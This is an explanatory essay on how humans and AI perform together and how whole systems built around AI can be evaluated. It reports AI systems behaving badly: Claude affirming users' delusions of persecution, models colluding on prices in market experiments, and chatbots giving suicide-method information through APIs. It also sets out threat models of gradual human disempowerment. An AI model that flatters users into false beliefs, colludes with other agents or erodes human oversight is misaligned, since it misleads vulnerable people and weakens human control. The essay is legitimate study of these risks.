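*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) traces the problem to the stage before a benchmark question begins. A doctor interviews a patient to turn their story into a description that can guide the next step, whereas an exam question supplies that description ready-made. The paper calls this difference the "preformulation gap" and tests whether models ask key questions first and correct patients' unsafe plans. If developers can train models to do this, part of the failure in Oxford was a fault in the model after all, one that medical exams do not measure.

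The trial's participants took part in autumn 2024, and today's models are much stronger. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but were unsure whether their users would do better too. The trial is good evidence that a model's score can differ from its users' score, but it doesn't reliably show how large the gap is now.

### Is a pair better than its better member?

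A person with a model can do better than the person alone, which researchers call *human augmentation*. If the pair also does better than the model alone, they call it *human-AI synergy*. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, and found augmentation on average but not synergy.

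Both comparisons use Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by how much individual scores vary. Human-AI pairs scored 0.64 higher than people alone, a medium-to-large effect, but 0.23 lower than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The shortfall came from tasks where people chose between set options. On tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, pairs scored 0.19 higher than the better of the two alone, but there were too few such results to rule out chance.

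It also mattered who was better to begin with. When people outperformed the AI, the pair beat both by 0.46, but when the AI outperformed people, the pair fell 0.54 short of the AI. In over 95% of the systems a person made the final decision, so the pair's accuracy depends on how well that person overrules the AI:

pair = AI alone + wrong AI answers the person corrects − right AI answers the person spoils

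Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that used the same set-up for several tasks. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 81% and the pair 90%. People corrected more of the AI's answers than they spoiled, for a net gain of 17 percentage points over the AI alone. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people managed only 55% and the pair 69%, a net loss of 4 points. If people and the AI made mistakes independently, someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored about 95% on the birds and 88% on the reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse at a task are also worse at knowing when to trust the AI.

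Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026, the same researchers published *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an update on generative AI for which AI agents found and read the studies. It covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier review. Human-AI pairs again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 results, because few experiments test the AI by itself. The researchers checked samples of just 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work, so some errors probably remain.

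The update confirms the pattern, but it doesn't show that stronger models have made it worse. The margins of error around −0.23 and −0.35 overlap widely, and because the update includes only peer-reviewed papers, it lags behind the newest models. The comparison is also slightly unfair to pairs, because it measures them against the person or the AI alone, whichever scored higher, and that score may be partly luck. Still, if pairs tend to do worse than the AI alone when the AI is better than the person, a stronger model could help its users more while leaving them further behind what it can do alone.

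Trials with doctors and medical students fit this account. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave some doctors GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the 50 doctors' median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without, while the model alone scored 16 points above the doctors without it. Students gained more in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a 2026 trial with 68 participants. They named the correct top diagnosis in 77.5% of cases with a model and 32.4% without. A better chatbot may explain some of this result, and so may the students' training, which helps them describe a case and judge the answer.

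### Pairs that beat both

Some pairs do achieve synergy. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people decided how much stock to order with the help of a standard ordering algorithm. When a language model revised the algorithm's recommendation before people made the final decision, the average score was 0.534. That is about 10% higher than the 0.484 for the better of the person and the language model working without each other.

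*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed the answers of 667 people to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People alone were right 55.5% of the time, GPT-4o 71% and Llama-3.1-8B 39%. After adjusting for question difficulty, the paper estimates that working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points and working with Llama raised it by 16. People with GPT-4o therefore did better than GPT-4o alone, and even Llama helped people, though it was less accurate than they were. People also improved on questions that the model could not answer alone, so they were not just copying its answers.

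Riedl and Weidmann credit back-and-forth conversation. They applied the same analysis to an earlier experiment in which 1,621 people received an AI's recommendation and explanation but could not reply. In that experiment, people with AI did worse than people alone on every question the AI got wrong. But the two experiments used different tasks and different AI, so conversation may not be the whole explanation. Conversation was not enough in the Oxford trial, where participants could talk to the models for as long as they liked. They had to decide which symptoms to mention, whereas a multiple-choice question contains the information needed to answer it.

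The people who did best alone were not always the ones who did best with AI. Even where Riedl and Weidmann could measure solo ability most precisely, at least 38% of the variation in people's ability to work with AI was unrelated to their solo ability. People whose messages showed more awareness of what information the model had tended to work better with it, but did no better alone. An employer that tests its staff and its model separately could therefore misjudge who will work well with the model.

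Dividing the work may also help. In the 2026 update, pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. This is only a correlation, since the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

### Trusting wrong advice

People who can't tell good advice from bad may ignore too much of it or accept too much. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate of the bias's size in medicine.

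In that experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong. The table shows how often radiologists gave the correct rating.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
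| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups look almost equally good when the suggestions are correct. How much the less experienced readers depended on the suggestions becomes clear only when the suggestions are wrong, so a hospital that tested its staff with a reliable system would not notice the problem. But the table does not include readers without any suggestion, and part of the difference may come from correct suggestions helping readers. An error rate of 30% after a perfect start is also a harsh test, although a real product might fail in much the same way when used on an unfamiliar kind of patient.

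Evidence from a real clinic is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a 2026 trial of a chatbot for patients about to see a specialist. The researchers tried to tell from doctors' notes whether the chatbot had been involved, but could do little better than guess. They also found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. Doctors do not seem to have copied the chatbot wholesale, but the test could easily have missed a few who accepted a bad suggestion.

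### Losing a skill

Even good advice may do harm if people get worse at working without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish endoscopy centres did without AI, before and after the centres introduced an AI system that points out polyps. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. A lower detection rate means a higher risk of later cancer, so if AI caused the drop, the harm would be serious.

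The study can't establish that using AI lowered the rate. It compared two periods rather than randomly assigning doctors to use AI, so a heavier workload or a different mix of patients in the second period could also have lowered it. Other researchers have found the opposite. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls its results a "reassuring signal" that doctors can learn from the system over time. The introduction to a 2026 Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, describes the evidence on both learning and deskilling as scarce, so deskilling in colonoscopy is neither established nor refuted.

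The benefit of these systems is modest too. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection* covers about 17,600 procedures and reports that doctors found adenomas in 29.5% of colonoscopies with AI and 27.3% without. The extra adenomas were mainly very small, and doctors found advanced adenomas no more often with AI. If both this two-point gain and the six-point loss in Poland are real, a hospital that used AI only some of the time could end up worse off, though the two figures come from different places and can't simply be subtracted. Testing the software alone would not reveal the problem, because the software would work as well as before.

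### Harm that builds up over many conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied a less visible kind of dependence in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Losing a skill does not count by itself, so someone who has GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars is not situationally disempowered.

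A transcript rarely shows what a person truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. In some conversations, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. In others, it wrote out romantic messages in full, with instructions on when to send them, and users kept returning to ask what to say next. Some users later regretted sending messages Claude had written, because the messages didn't sound like them.

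Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might severely distort a user's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which would be about 76,000 a day if there were 100 million conversations daily. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those on software. The researchers found signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations. They consider this a lower bound, since people who regret a decision may never return to tell the chatbot.

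Claude Opus 4.5 did the rating, and over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale from none to severe, because a rating that is off by one level can turn a moderate case into a severe one. The exact rates are therefore uncertain.

Each rating also covers a single conversation. Distortion often escalated within a conversation, as users built on each confirmation to make larger claims. Sharma and colleagues argue that the effects also add up across conversations, because someone who acts on a false belief may change their circumstances and then bring the new circumstances to the next conversation. This is plausible, but they did not follow individual users, so they have not shown that it happens.

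We also can't work out a person's risk from the rate per conversation. If every conversation carried the same independent risk, someone who had 1,000 of them would have a 53% chance of at least one severe distortion of reality. The real risk is probably much lower for most people and much higher for a few, because these distortions are concentrated in personal topics and among vulnerable users.

Among conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average. Developers use such ratings in training, which could create a feedback loop like the one in X's feed, where the algorithm learns from whatever gets a response. Sharma and colleagues also examined a preference model, a program that scores answers during training. It sometimes favoured the more disempowering answer, although its developers had trained it to favour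 helpful, honest and harmless ones. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, but different users may have started leaving ratings.

All this concerns individuals and their decisions. If humans lost influence over the economy or the state, the harm would be different and more lasting.

### More ideas than a laboratory can test

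An organisation can also fail to benefit from a model that helps every person in it. When AI speeds up early stages of research such as thinking of hypotheses, later stages such as testing and checking can become the bottleneck.

Suppose a laboratory comes up with 10 hypotheses a month and can test all 10. With AI, it comes up with 20 but can test only 12. It has twice as many hypotheses but tests only 20% more, and the backlog grows by 8 a month. Someone who evaluated the AI by how many good ideas it produced would greatly overestimate the laboratory's gain.

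Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, treats how to validate AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for policymakers and science funders. The company develops such AI, and its judgement is not based on a measurement of how many ideas are waiting to be tested.

Even with a longer backlog, the scientists in the example may learn more than when they had ten hypotheses and tested them all, if they can tell which 12 of their 20 are most promising. They would have to choose among the AI's suggestions much better than the Oxford participants did, though they also know far more about their subject.

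## Can the economy and the state drift from what people want?

A user who gets poor advice from a chatbot can ignore it or stop using it. People have less choice about the economy they work in and the state that governs them, and these are combined systems too, the largest that AI has entered. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could slowly lose influence over both without any AI seizing power or disobeying anyone. They call this *gradual disempowerment*. Their argument has six steps:

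1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. They serve people partly because people steer them on purpose, and partly because they cannot run without people's work, taxes, attention and cooperation.
3. As AI replaces people in these roles, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift from what people want.
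4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Losing influence over one system makes it harder to keep influence over the others.
6. If this goes far enough, people will be unable to command resources or affect decisions, and may not even be able to support themselves.

The second step distinguishes two kinds of alignment. *Explicit alignment* comes from things people do to steer a system, such as voting or boycotting a company. *Implicit alignment* comes from the system's dependence on people. Shops sell coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want wages, and customers can buy it because they earn wages too. Even a dictator needs guards, who might refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues think implicit alignment matters more and is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. Explicit alignment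 can also depend on implicit alignment. For example, a strike only works if the employer needs the strikers.

The third step does not require a faulty model. A firm's AI cuts costs and a ministry's AI drafts regulations, both as instructed, while an AI companion keeps its user company. Each could match its specification perfectly, and no test of the model would measure how many people it had replaced in the economy or the government.

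Kulveit and colleagues also distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. Suppose the economy grows tenfold while the share of spending that people control falls from 100% to 20%. People can buy twice as much as before, but others decide what happens to four-fifths of the economy. This is *relative disempowerment*. If their share fell to 5%, people could buy only half as much as before, and some might struggle to meet basic needs. This is *absolute disempowerment*, and it could also happen at a 20% share if AI businesses bid up the price of land and energy.

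### From wages to the state's interests

A hypothetical country can illustrate the link between wages and political power. It taxes wages at 30% and profits at 20%. AI then doubles the size of its economy, but wages fall by two-thirds.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 | 20 |
| Profits | 40 | 180 |
| Tax from wages | 18 | 6 |
| Tax from profits | 8 | 36 |
| Total tax | 26 | 42 |
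| Extra tax if wages rise by 10% | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Extra tax if profits rise by 10% | 0.8 | 3.6 |

The government is richer than it was before AI, but the share of its revenue that comes from wages has fallen from 69% to 14%. Before AI, a policy that raised wages by a tenth, such as better schools, brought in more than twice as much tax as one that raised profits by a tenth. Now it brings in a sixth as much as the policy that raises profits. A finance minister who cares only about revenue would therefore switch from favouring schools to favouring data centres.

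Kulveit and colleagues argue that states' need for skilled workers and willing soldiers helped produce public education and wider political rights. If AI also does much of the work of the police and the army, the government has less to fear from unrest and fewer officers who might refuse to suppress it.

The country in the example could still afford to compensate everyone. Take-home pay has fallen from 42 to 14, and the government could replace all the lost pay by paying out its extra revenue and raising the tax on profits from 20% to about 27%. This would solve the economic problem, but citizens would then rely for two-thirds of their income on a government that needed very little from them and had less reason to listen to them.

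### Why the three systems may not check one another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, the state and public opinion influence each other in both directions. A healthy state might restrain a harmful economy, and public opinion might restrain a harmful state, but companies can also use their money to influence legislation and public attitudes, as tobacco companies did for decades. An AI company whose profits depend on light regulation has similar reasons to lobby, and more money to do it with as AI takes over more work.

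In *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) add that earlier concentrations of power usually left ordinary people some other source of strength. When the rich captured a government, people could still organise or threaten unrest, and when a state built up its police, it still needed workers. AI could weaken people's economic, political, military and cultural leverage at the same time, leaving none strong enough to help them recover the others.

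Culture is the least familiar part of the argument. Ideas and customs have always needed people to carry them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems write, select and pass on much of what people read, a harmful idea could keep spreading without healthy human followers. Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, considers cultural drift the most dangerous kind because it is hard to notice. People notice when they lose a job, but if their culture changes what they want, they may not feel they have lost anything.

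This is possible, but Sahoo overstates it. The Twitter users in Milli and colleagues' audit could tell that they did not prefer the political posts the algorithm chose for them. Sahoo also treats it as established that recommendation algorithms have radicalised politics. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues reviewed the research and found that fears about filter bubbles have been overstated.

### Which premises rest on evidence?

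Some of the six steps are easier to verify than others. The fourth has direct support, since X's feed amplified posts that conflicted with users' own values because the company rewarded replies. Historical cases such as tobacco lobbying show that influence can spread as the fifth step describes, but not that it usually outweighs the checks on it. The first is a broad judgement, and Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that today's institutions often fail people.

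The third step contains two claims. The first is that AI is replacing people in the economy, which economists can track with figures such as labour's share of income. The second is that a state that needs its citizens less will also serve them less. This is harder to test because no state has yet lived mainly off AI, so the argument relies on an analogy with *rentier states*, which live off income such as oil revenue instead of broad taxation. Political scientists have found that such states tend to be less accountable to their citizens. A government that doesn't tax people faces less pressure to give them a say, and it can use the oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal.

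The analogy to oil states may exaggerate the danger, because many of them had weak democratic institutions before the money arrived. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and remains one. But the analogy may also understate the danger, because even an oil state needs people to staff its ministries and its army, and AI could do much of that work. A government living off AI profits would also depend on the companies that earn them, so power might pass from the state to those companies. The comparison makes the third step plausible, but we can't use it to predict how far an established democracy would drift.

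The last step is an extrapolation from the others and has the least evidence, since nobody has observed a society in which all people have lost their influence.

### When effort stops working as a filter

People can lose some of their influence over government even if AI doesn't replace a single official. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out that public bodies have always relied on the effort it takes to write to them. Writing an appeal or a comment on a proposed rule takes hours, which keeps the number down to what staff can read. *Undermining Mental Proof* (2024) explains that putting thought into something is also a credible sign of caring about it, because thinking takes effort, and that AI removes this sign by making the result easy to imitate.

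Suppose 1,000 tenants have a complaint about their landlords, and the time each would be willing to spend on it ranges evenly from nothing to 10 hours. If a complaint takes eight hours to write, the 200 tenants who care most will send one, and an ombudsman with time to read 300 can read them all. If AI cuts the work to half an hour, 950 tenants will send one. An ombudsman who picks 300 at random will then read complaints from only about 63 of the original 200 tenants.

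No tenant or model has done anything wrong, since each AI helped its user write an honest complaint. This is a clearer example of well-behaved parts producing a bad overall result than many of the experiments with AI teams. But the old filter was also unfair. It measured how much time and skill people had as well as how much they cared, so some of the 750 newcomers may have better cases than the original 200.

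Official figures are consistent with such a flood. Schmitz's *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (2026) examines 84 possible cases in 11 jurisdictions. Сизов reports in *Агенти штучного інтелекту завалюють державні служби своїми запитами* (2026), a Ukrainian news article on the study, that complaints to Britain's housing ombudsman rose from 2,600 in 2022 to just over 7,000 in 2025, and complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rose fivefold. In most of the 84 cases, numbers were roughly flat until 2022 and then grew faster and faster as AI spread. Schmitz does not claim that AI caused the growth, and worse housing or a better-known ombudsman could also produce more complaints. But AI probably caused at least some of the growth, because so many unrelated services show the same pattern.

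Applications for research funding have risen similarly. Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026) reports that applications to 12 funders were on average 57% higher in 2025 than in 2022, and that bids for the European Union's Marie Curie fellowships rose by 142%. In *Jubilee for Dysfunctional Institutions*, Munger describes an analysis by Bulla and Mikula, who found that the share of Marie Curie proposals above a given score was steady from 2018 to 2024 and jumped in 2025. The proposals may really have improved, but if AI gives every applicant a polished text, reviewers lose one way to tell strong applicants from weak ones.

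The best-known case of flooding in rulemaking is more ambiguous. In June 2025, the air-quality regulator for much of Southern California voted on fees for new gas furnaces and water heaters. Agenda items usually attract a handful of comments, but this one drew more than 20,000 objections through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered platform for campaigns. According to Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, staff contacted a small sample of the senders. Only five replied, and three said they knew nothing about the message sent in their name. The board rejected the fees, seven to five.

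The headline overstates the evidence. Nobody outside the campaign knows how it used AI, and five replies are too few to estimate how many messages were false. The board had other reasons to vote no, including a federal prosecutor's threat to sue and opposition from residents worried about the cost. Sending messages in other people's names is also ordinary fraud. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests checking that each comment comes from a real person, which might have stopped some of these messages. But this check would not help the ombudsman, whose 950 tenants are all real.

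In *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, Marcum and Paine (2026), both former federal officials who handled public comments, note that American law requires agencies to consider the substance of the arguments in federal rulemaking, not how many people make them. An agency could therefore ignore 20,000 copies of one point, but it still has to find the few comments that contain a new one, which becomes harder when AI rewords every copy.

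Public bodies respond by putting up new barriers. In April 2026, Ireland's Commissioner for Environmental Information stopped accepting appeals by email and now takes them only by web form or post. According to TheStory.ie's *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email* (2026), officials wanted fewer long AI-written submissions full of errors. Some worried that the change would exclude people who struggle with technology, and one doubted it would work, since anyone can paste AI text into a form. Another admitted that the office had not yet seen many such appeals but was sure they were coming. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues predict this reaction and warn that it favours people with the resources to get past each new barrier.

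The ombudsman's office could instead use AI to read the AI-written complaints. Policy Horizons Canada's *AI in Assessments and Evaluations* (2025) reports that institutions receiving large numbers of AI-written applications are already turning to AI to assess them. This might save the office, and a good system might find the strongest 300 complaints better than tired staff could. But AI would then decide which complaints a person ever saw, so a bias in it could silence the same kind of complainant every time.

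### If people own the machines

*Gradual Disempowerment* has drawn detailed criticism from people who take the risks of AI seriously. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes posted online, first makes the economic objection that even if nobody earns wages, someone owns the AI systems and collects their income. In the tax example, all 180 of the profits belong to people. If AI systems did earn wages, the supply of new copies might push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax the rest.

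In reply, Kulveit and colleagues cite England's landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution with most of the wealth and political connections but lost power to entrepreneurs as new sources of wealth grew. This is good evidence that today's owners may be replaced, but weaker evidence that nobody will own the machines, because the aristocrats lost power to other people.

For AI to take control of wealth from everyone who owns it, either the law would have to let AI own property, or people's AI systems would have to spend their owners' money in ways that did not serve those owners. Competition does not obviously require letting AI own property, since an owner can let an AI invest freely and still keep the returns. An AI that misuses its owner's money is misaligned in the ordinary sense, so the argument for the second possibility no longer holds "even if every AI follows its instructions".

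The critique accepts that ownership would be very unequal and that most people could lose their influence. It rates a world where technical alignment is solved but everyone is still disempowered as about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. That figure is only a guess, but the reasoning behind it is sound. The case that most people would gradually lose power is much stronger than the case that everyone would. If a small group of owners ran the economy for themselves, system-level alignment would still have failed, because the economy affects everyone else too.

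### Votes, offices and AI advisers

People would also keep their legal powers. Presidents would still hold office, voters could still remove them, and a government would still need people's votes even if it no longer needed their taxes. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) replies that citizens could keep the right to vote while the real decisions were made elsewhere.

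*The Chancellor Trap* (2026) uses a historical case to show how this might happen. In 1380, China's Hongwu Emperor abolished the post of prime minister to hold all executive power personally. No emperor could handle all the paperwork, so secretaries began reading incoming documents and attaching a slip with a proposed reply. The emperor could approve a well-written slip with little effort, but to reject one he had to work through the problem again. An official who receives hundreds of fluent AI drafts a day is in a similar position, and the radiologists who followed wrong suggestions show how easily people defer.

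The comparison is limited because drafting takes power from an emperor only if the drafts differ from what he would have decided after studying the matter. A secretary who wrote exactly what the emperor wanted would have made him more powerful. According to the critique, officials with well-aligned AI would therefore gain by handing over the work, and not doing so could be a grave mistake.

Ordinary voters' legal power is less secure than that of officials, because it depends on judges, police officers and soldiers to enforce election results. A government that had replaced many of these people with AI would find it easier to ignore a result. The objection is therefore strongest in countries where people still hold those posts.

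Another defence is to give everyone an AI adviser that represents their interests. The critique argues that leaders with truthful advisers would see the danger coming, and that they are few enough to agree to avoid it. This is plausible, since agreements between a few parties are easier to sustain, as with price-fixing. Advisers are less promising for a whole population. An adviser can tell a worker that the government plans to cut her benefits, but it can't restore the leverage that the threat of a strike gave her. If everyone's adviser also files every claim it can, the ombudsman will be flooded with claims.

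People might not choose truthful advisers either. The critique itself describes a world with about 20 leading AI companies and hundreds of smaller firms adapting their models, in which most customers prefer an AI that flatters them and plays down what they are losing. Users also gave higher ratings to potentially disempowering conversations with Claude, which suggests a similar preference. Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete against teams of humans and AI before they compete against AI alone. If those teams win because their human members have stopped exercising their own judgement, the economy could drift from human values while people still formally do the work.

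### Slow adoption and past automation

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and reject the idea that it is a coming rival to humanity. Factories took decades to use electricity well because owners had to redesign buildings and reorganise work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy just as slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous, and more and more human work to consist of directing and supervising AI. On this view, people would keep control because organisations change slowly and someone has to answer for the results.

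If they are right, societies have time to respond. In the critique, the gradual pace is also a reason to leave much of the work until later, when people will understand the problem better and have stronger AI to help. But time only helps if people can still change course at the end of it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that what matters is whether people can take a task back in practice. A hospital may have the right to switch off its AI but be unable to because nobody on the staff remembers how to do the work. Kulveit and colleagues think this loss of skill could begin before AI can do a job well, as people stop training for work they expect it to take over.

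Slow adoption also protects an institution only from its own use of AI, not from other people's. The Irish appeals office did not have to adopt AI to receive AI-written appeals. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues respond to the related view that societies adapt by themselves. They argue that societies may have to adjust in years instead of decades, and that concentrated wealth can damage the institutions that would have to adjust. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore a strong objection to forecasts of rapid change, but a weaker one to the claim about where the change leads.

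Past automation provides the most hopeful evidence. Machines took over weaving, washing and arithmetic, and people became richer. By Kulveit and colleagues' own figures, workers have received around 60% of American national income for over a century, despite this automation. But they argue that each earlier machine did a narrow set of tasks, so people could move to others. A calculator still needed someone who knew what to calculate. An AI that can do almost any mental work could also do the new jobs it created.

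We can't tell from history whether any large class of work will remain for people, because that depends on AI's future abilities and costs and on what customers will still prefer a person to do. We may not be able to tell from wages soon either. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from economic research, wages rise for a while as automation spreads, then collapse before automation is complete. Several years of rising wages would therefore be consistent with both their argument and the hopeful one.

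## How can a combined system be tested?

Testers of a combined system first have to decide what belongs to it. Before the US midterm elections in November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested how seven AI products answered common questions copied from Google's autocomplete suggestions, and published the results as *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026). In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. A third of Claude's answers were wrong or out of date, as were a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

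According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the developer interface, or *API*, which lets programmers send text straight to a model. The public website may add standing instructions, filters or web search. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the website; if so, ordinary voters saw similar errors. But Anthropic's objection was reasonable. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* had described an earlier test in which experts judged about half of the models' answers inaccurate, and Anthropic and Meta told Proof News that they had not added their chatbots' election safeguards to their APIs.

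A model can respond very differently through its API than through its public product. Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Suicide-Related Responses from AI Chatbots through Consumer-Facing Interfaces and APIs*, put 30 questions about suicide to five models, 100 times each by both routes. They counted how often the models gave specific information instead of refusing or referring the user to a crisis line. For high-risk questions, the models did so in 80.1% of answers through the API and 48.4% through the public product. For very high-risk questions, the figures were 24.8% and 4.6%.

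A tester can't adjust an API score to estimate how safe the public product is, because the difference between the two varies by model. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a troubled user in 56 conversations with ChatGPT. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as treating a delusion as true, through the API as on the website. With ChatGPT-5 the difference was smaller, and the website showed more harmful behaviour. When the researchers retested the same API model two months later, its behaviour had completely reversed. They had only 14 conversations for each combination of model and route, so the sizes of these differences are rough estimates.

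Public products also change during a test. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) reports that around 2 February 2026, partway through its study, Google's AI replaced its written summaries with lists of links, especially for questions about elections. A useful test report therefore has to give the date, how testers accessed the product, and any standing instructions and tools.

API tests are still useful because other companies build products on the APIs. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Online Harms AI Audit* found that Claude's protection was mainly in the model and Meta's in a separate filter in the product. A company that built a voting assistant on Meta's model alone would need to add its own filter, and a test of Meta's app would not reveal this.

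### From answers to consequences

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh et al., 2023) sorts safety tests into three layers. *Capability* tests examine the AI system and its technical parts, such as how often it makes false statements. *Human interaction* tests examine the people using the system, such as whether they believe those statements. *Systemic impact* tests examine the society, economy or environment around the system, such as whether people come to trust the news less.

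The voting study was a capability test of whole products. It counted answers that could mislead a voter, but finding out whether voters believed those answers or checked them elsewhere would take a test of human interaction. A test of systemic impact might look for lower turnout where many people relied on chatbots. Results from one layer can also suggest where to look in another. The products refused or failed to answer 32% of voting questions in Spanish and 14% of the same questions in English, so a researcher studying turnout has reason to look at Spanish-speaking voters.

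Weidinger and colleagues collected the safety evaluations they knew of up to October 2023 and found few that covered human interaction or systemic impact. Testing has improved only partly since then. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that audits of system and organisational safety are still uncommon. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes tests of AI agents' reliability as limited and unstandardised, and finds limited evidence on collusion and correlated failures. Anthropic has published experiments with groups of agents since that report came out in February, but a few experiments by a developer on its own models do not fill the gap.

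*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) argues that models with similar capability scores can behave differently enough towards users to produce different outcomes. Better capability tests will therefore not be enough to test a combined system. The paper calls for tests that use long, adaptive conversations, and for researchers to eventually check the results against what happens to real people.

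Teams of AI agents do not fit neatly into the three layers. A team may have no human user, so its failures are not failures of human interaction. Testing each agent's capabilities will not detect these failures either, so such teams need a separate test.

### One agent against a group

Shen and colleagues' consultancy experiment was a *paired comparison*, in which a single agent and a group of its copies do the same task. Researchers should run both many times and use judges who don't know which produced which result. Both should have the same model, tools and information, and a similar amount of computing power. Otherwise a group of eight might do better or worse just because it used eight times as much.

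The method needs few enough resources for researchers to change one feature at a time, as Srinivasan and colleagues did when they added a safety lead to some teams. But it takes more runs than many experiments have had. In one of Huang and colleagues' set-ups, sellers colluded in none of five markets. If the true rate were one in three, there would still be a 13% chance of seeing no collusion in five markets. A tester would need 59 runs, with no collusion in any of them, to rule out a rate above 5% with 95% confidence.

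Some groups have no single-agent counterpart. Anthropic's three agents had instructions to rewrite one program in three different languages, and no single agent could do all of that. Researchers then need some other baseline. In a market, they can use the prices under full competition and under a perfect cartel:

collusion index = (actual price − competitive price) / (cartel price − competitive price)

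In the earlier example of three shops, competition would push the price down to about $10 and a cartel would charge $15. If the shops' agents settled on $13, the index would be 0.6. The index also helps distinguish collusion from fierce competition, since either can produce matching prices. Outside an experiment, however, the two reference prices are hard to know.

Developers have begun to include multi-agent tests in *system cards*, the reports on abilities and risks that they publish with new models. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview covers Andon Labs' simulated vending businesses, but Anthropic published its experiments with lying scouts and large coding teams separately, as research. The vending simulation is a reasonable test of how a model treats competitors. It could not have predicted how badly Mythos Preview teams did on the sepsis task, because no agent in it has to take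 responsibility for a colleague's work.

### Trials with real users

A trial of human-AI pairs should measure how well people do with their usual resources, how well the AI does alone, and how well they do together. Researchers assign people at random to work with or without the AI, so that the groups differ only by chance in skill or workload. Vaccaro and colleagues found that many experiments don't measure the AI alone. Without that measurement, researchers can't tell whether people improved the AI's answers or made them worse. Researchers can also catch problems that an ordinary trial misses by planting wrong suggestions at a known rate, as in the mammogram experiment, and by testing people again later without the AI to see whether they have lost a skill.

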